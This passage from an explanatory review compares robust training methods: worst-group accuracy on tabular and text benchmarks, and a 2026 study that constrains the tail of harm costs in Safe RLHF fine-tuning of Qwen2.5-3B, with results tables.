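| 0.2 | 37.2% | 3% of n |
| 0.1 | 37.1% | 0.6% of n |

No setting did better than training on the average loss. A moderate limit made almost no difference, and looser limits lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. On the income data, every value of α below 1 also lowered worst-group accuracy.

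Kim and colleagues include results from an earlier benchmark by other researchers, who trained small networks from scratch on the same five datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 45.6% with CVaR, 47.8% with chi-squared DRO and 47.2% with Just Train Twice, compared with 44.7% for a similar network trained with ERM. These methods can therefore beat ERM slightly, but they remain more than 20 points below the methods that use true groups.

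At least on tabular data, weighting individual examples by their losses gave no gain, whereas weighting groups, even estimated ones, gave a large gain with the same pre-trained model and the same 8,320 parameters.

### Controlling the tail of harm in language models

The 2026 evidence on spectral risks in language models concerns a different goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that score highly under a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of responses. A variant called Safe RLHF also trains a cost model on comparisons of how harmful responses are, and keeps the average cost below a limit. A language model can meet that limit and still produce a few very harmful responses.

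Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Let Q_ref(q) be the cost that a share q of the starting model's responses does not exceed, and Q_new(q) the same quantity for the model in training. The constraint is

∫₀¹ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where w is a spectrum and κ is the required improvement. If the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, the constraint lowers the spectral risk with spectrum w by at least κ.

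Without that condition, the guarantee is weaker, because the constraint counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose w is uniform and κ = 10. A model whose costs are 20 lower over the better half of its responses satisfies the constraint, even if its costs are 30 higher over the worse half and its average cost has risen by 5. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the condition and say that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

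They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each constraint. The second column of the table gives the percentage of test responses that the cost model rated safe. The last column gives wins and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging which of two responses was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

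| Constraint | Safe responses | Wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55% | 12% and 68% |
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – |
| Quantiles, uniform weights | 92% | 38% and 40% |
| Quantiles, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% and 25% |
| Quantiles, exponential weights | 96% | 28% and 20% |
| Quantiles, power weights | 96% | 30% and 21% |

Most of the improvement over the starting model comes from constraining cost at all. The tail-weighted versions add three or four percentage points to the share of safe responses, with little variation between seeds. On HarmBench, the exponential and power weights do modestly better than Safe RLHF, while the difference for CVaR is smaller than the variation between seeds. The HarmBench result is more independent than the share of safe responses, which was measured with the same cost model that guided the training.

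As expected, CVaR weights lowered the CVaR of the cost compared with Safe RLHF but raised its average, and the responses got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. The exponential and power weights each lowered the corresponding spectral risk, though by not much more than the variation between seeds, and kept helpfulness about the same.

This study measured tails and averages of a cost over all prompts, not worst-group performance. It did not separate the prompts by subject, language or type of user, so the remaining harmful responses could be concentrated in one group. It also did not compare the spectral constraints with training on a more balanced set of prompts.

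### Size of the gains over simpler baselines

The table compares adaptive weights with the best balanced alternative in each setting, or with the closest baseline if there was no balanced alternative. Differences are in percentage points of worst-group accuracy, except in the last row.

| Setting | Group labels in training | Adaptive method | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | All examples | Group DRO | Group-balanced sampling | +8.4 |
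| CelebA | All examples | Group DRO | Group subsampling | +1.3 |
| Waterbirds | All examples | Group DRO | Group subsampling | −2.0 |
| CivilComments | All examples | Group DRO | Group-balanced sampling | −2.1 |
| Five tabular datasets | All examples | DR-TFM, true groups | Group-balanced context | +1.7 |
| Five tabular datasets | None | DR-TFM, estimated groups | Class-balanced fine-tuning | +24.2 |
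| Five tabular datasets | None | Chi-squared risk over single rows | Average loss | −0.2 to −10.2 |
| Harmful responses | None | Exponential spectral constraint | Limit on average cost | +3 in the share of safe responses |
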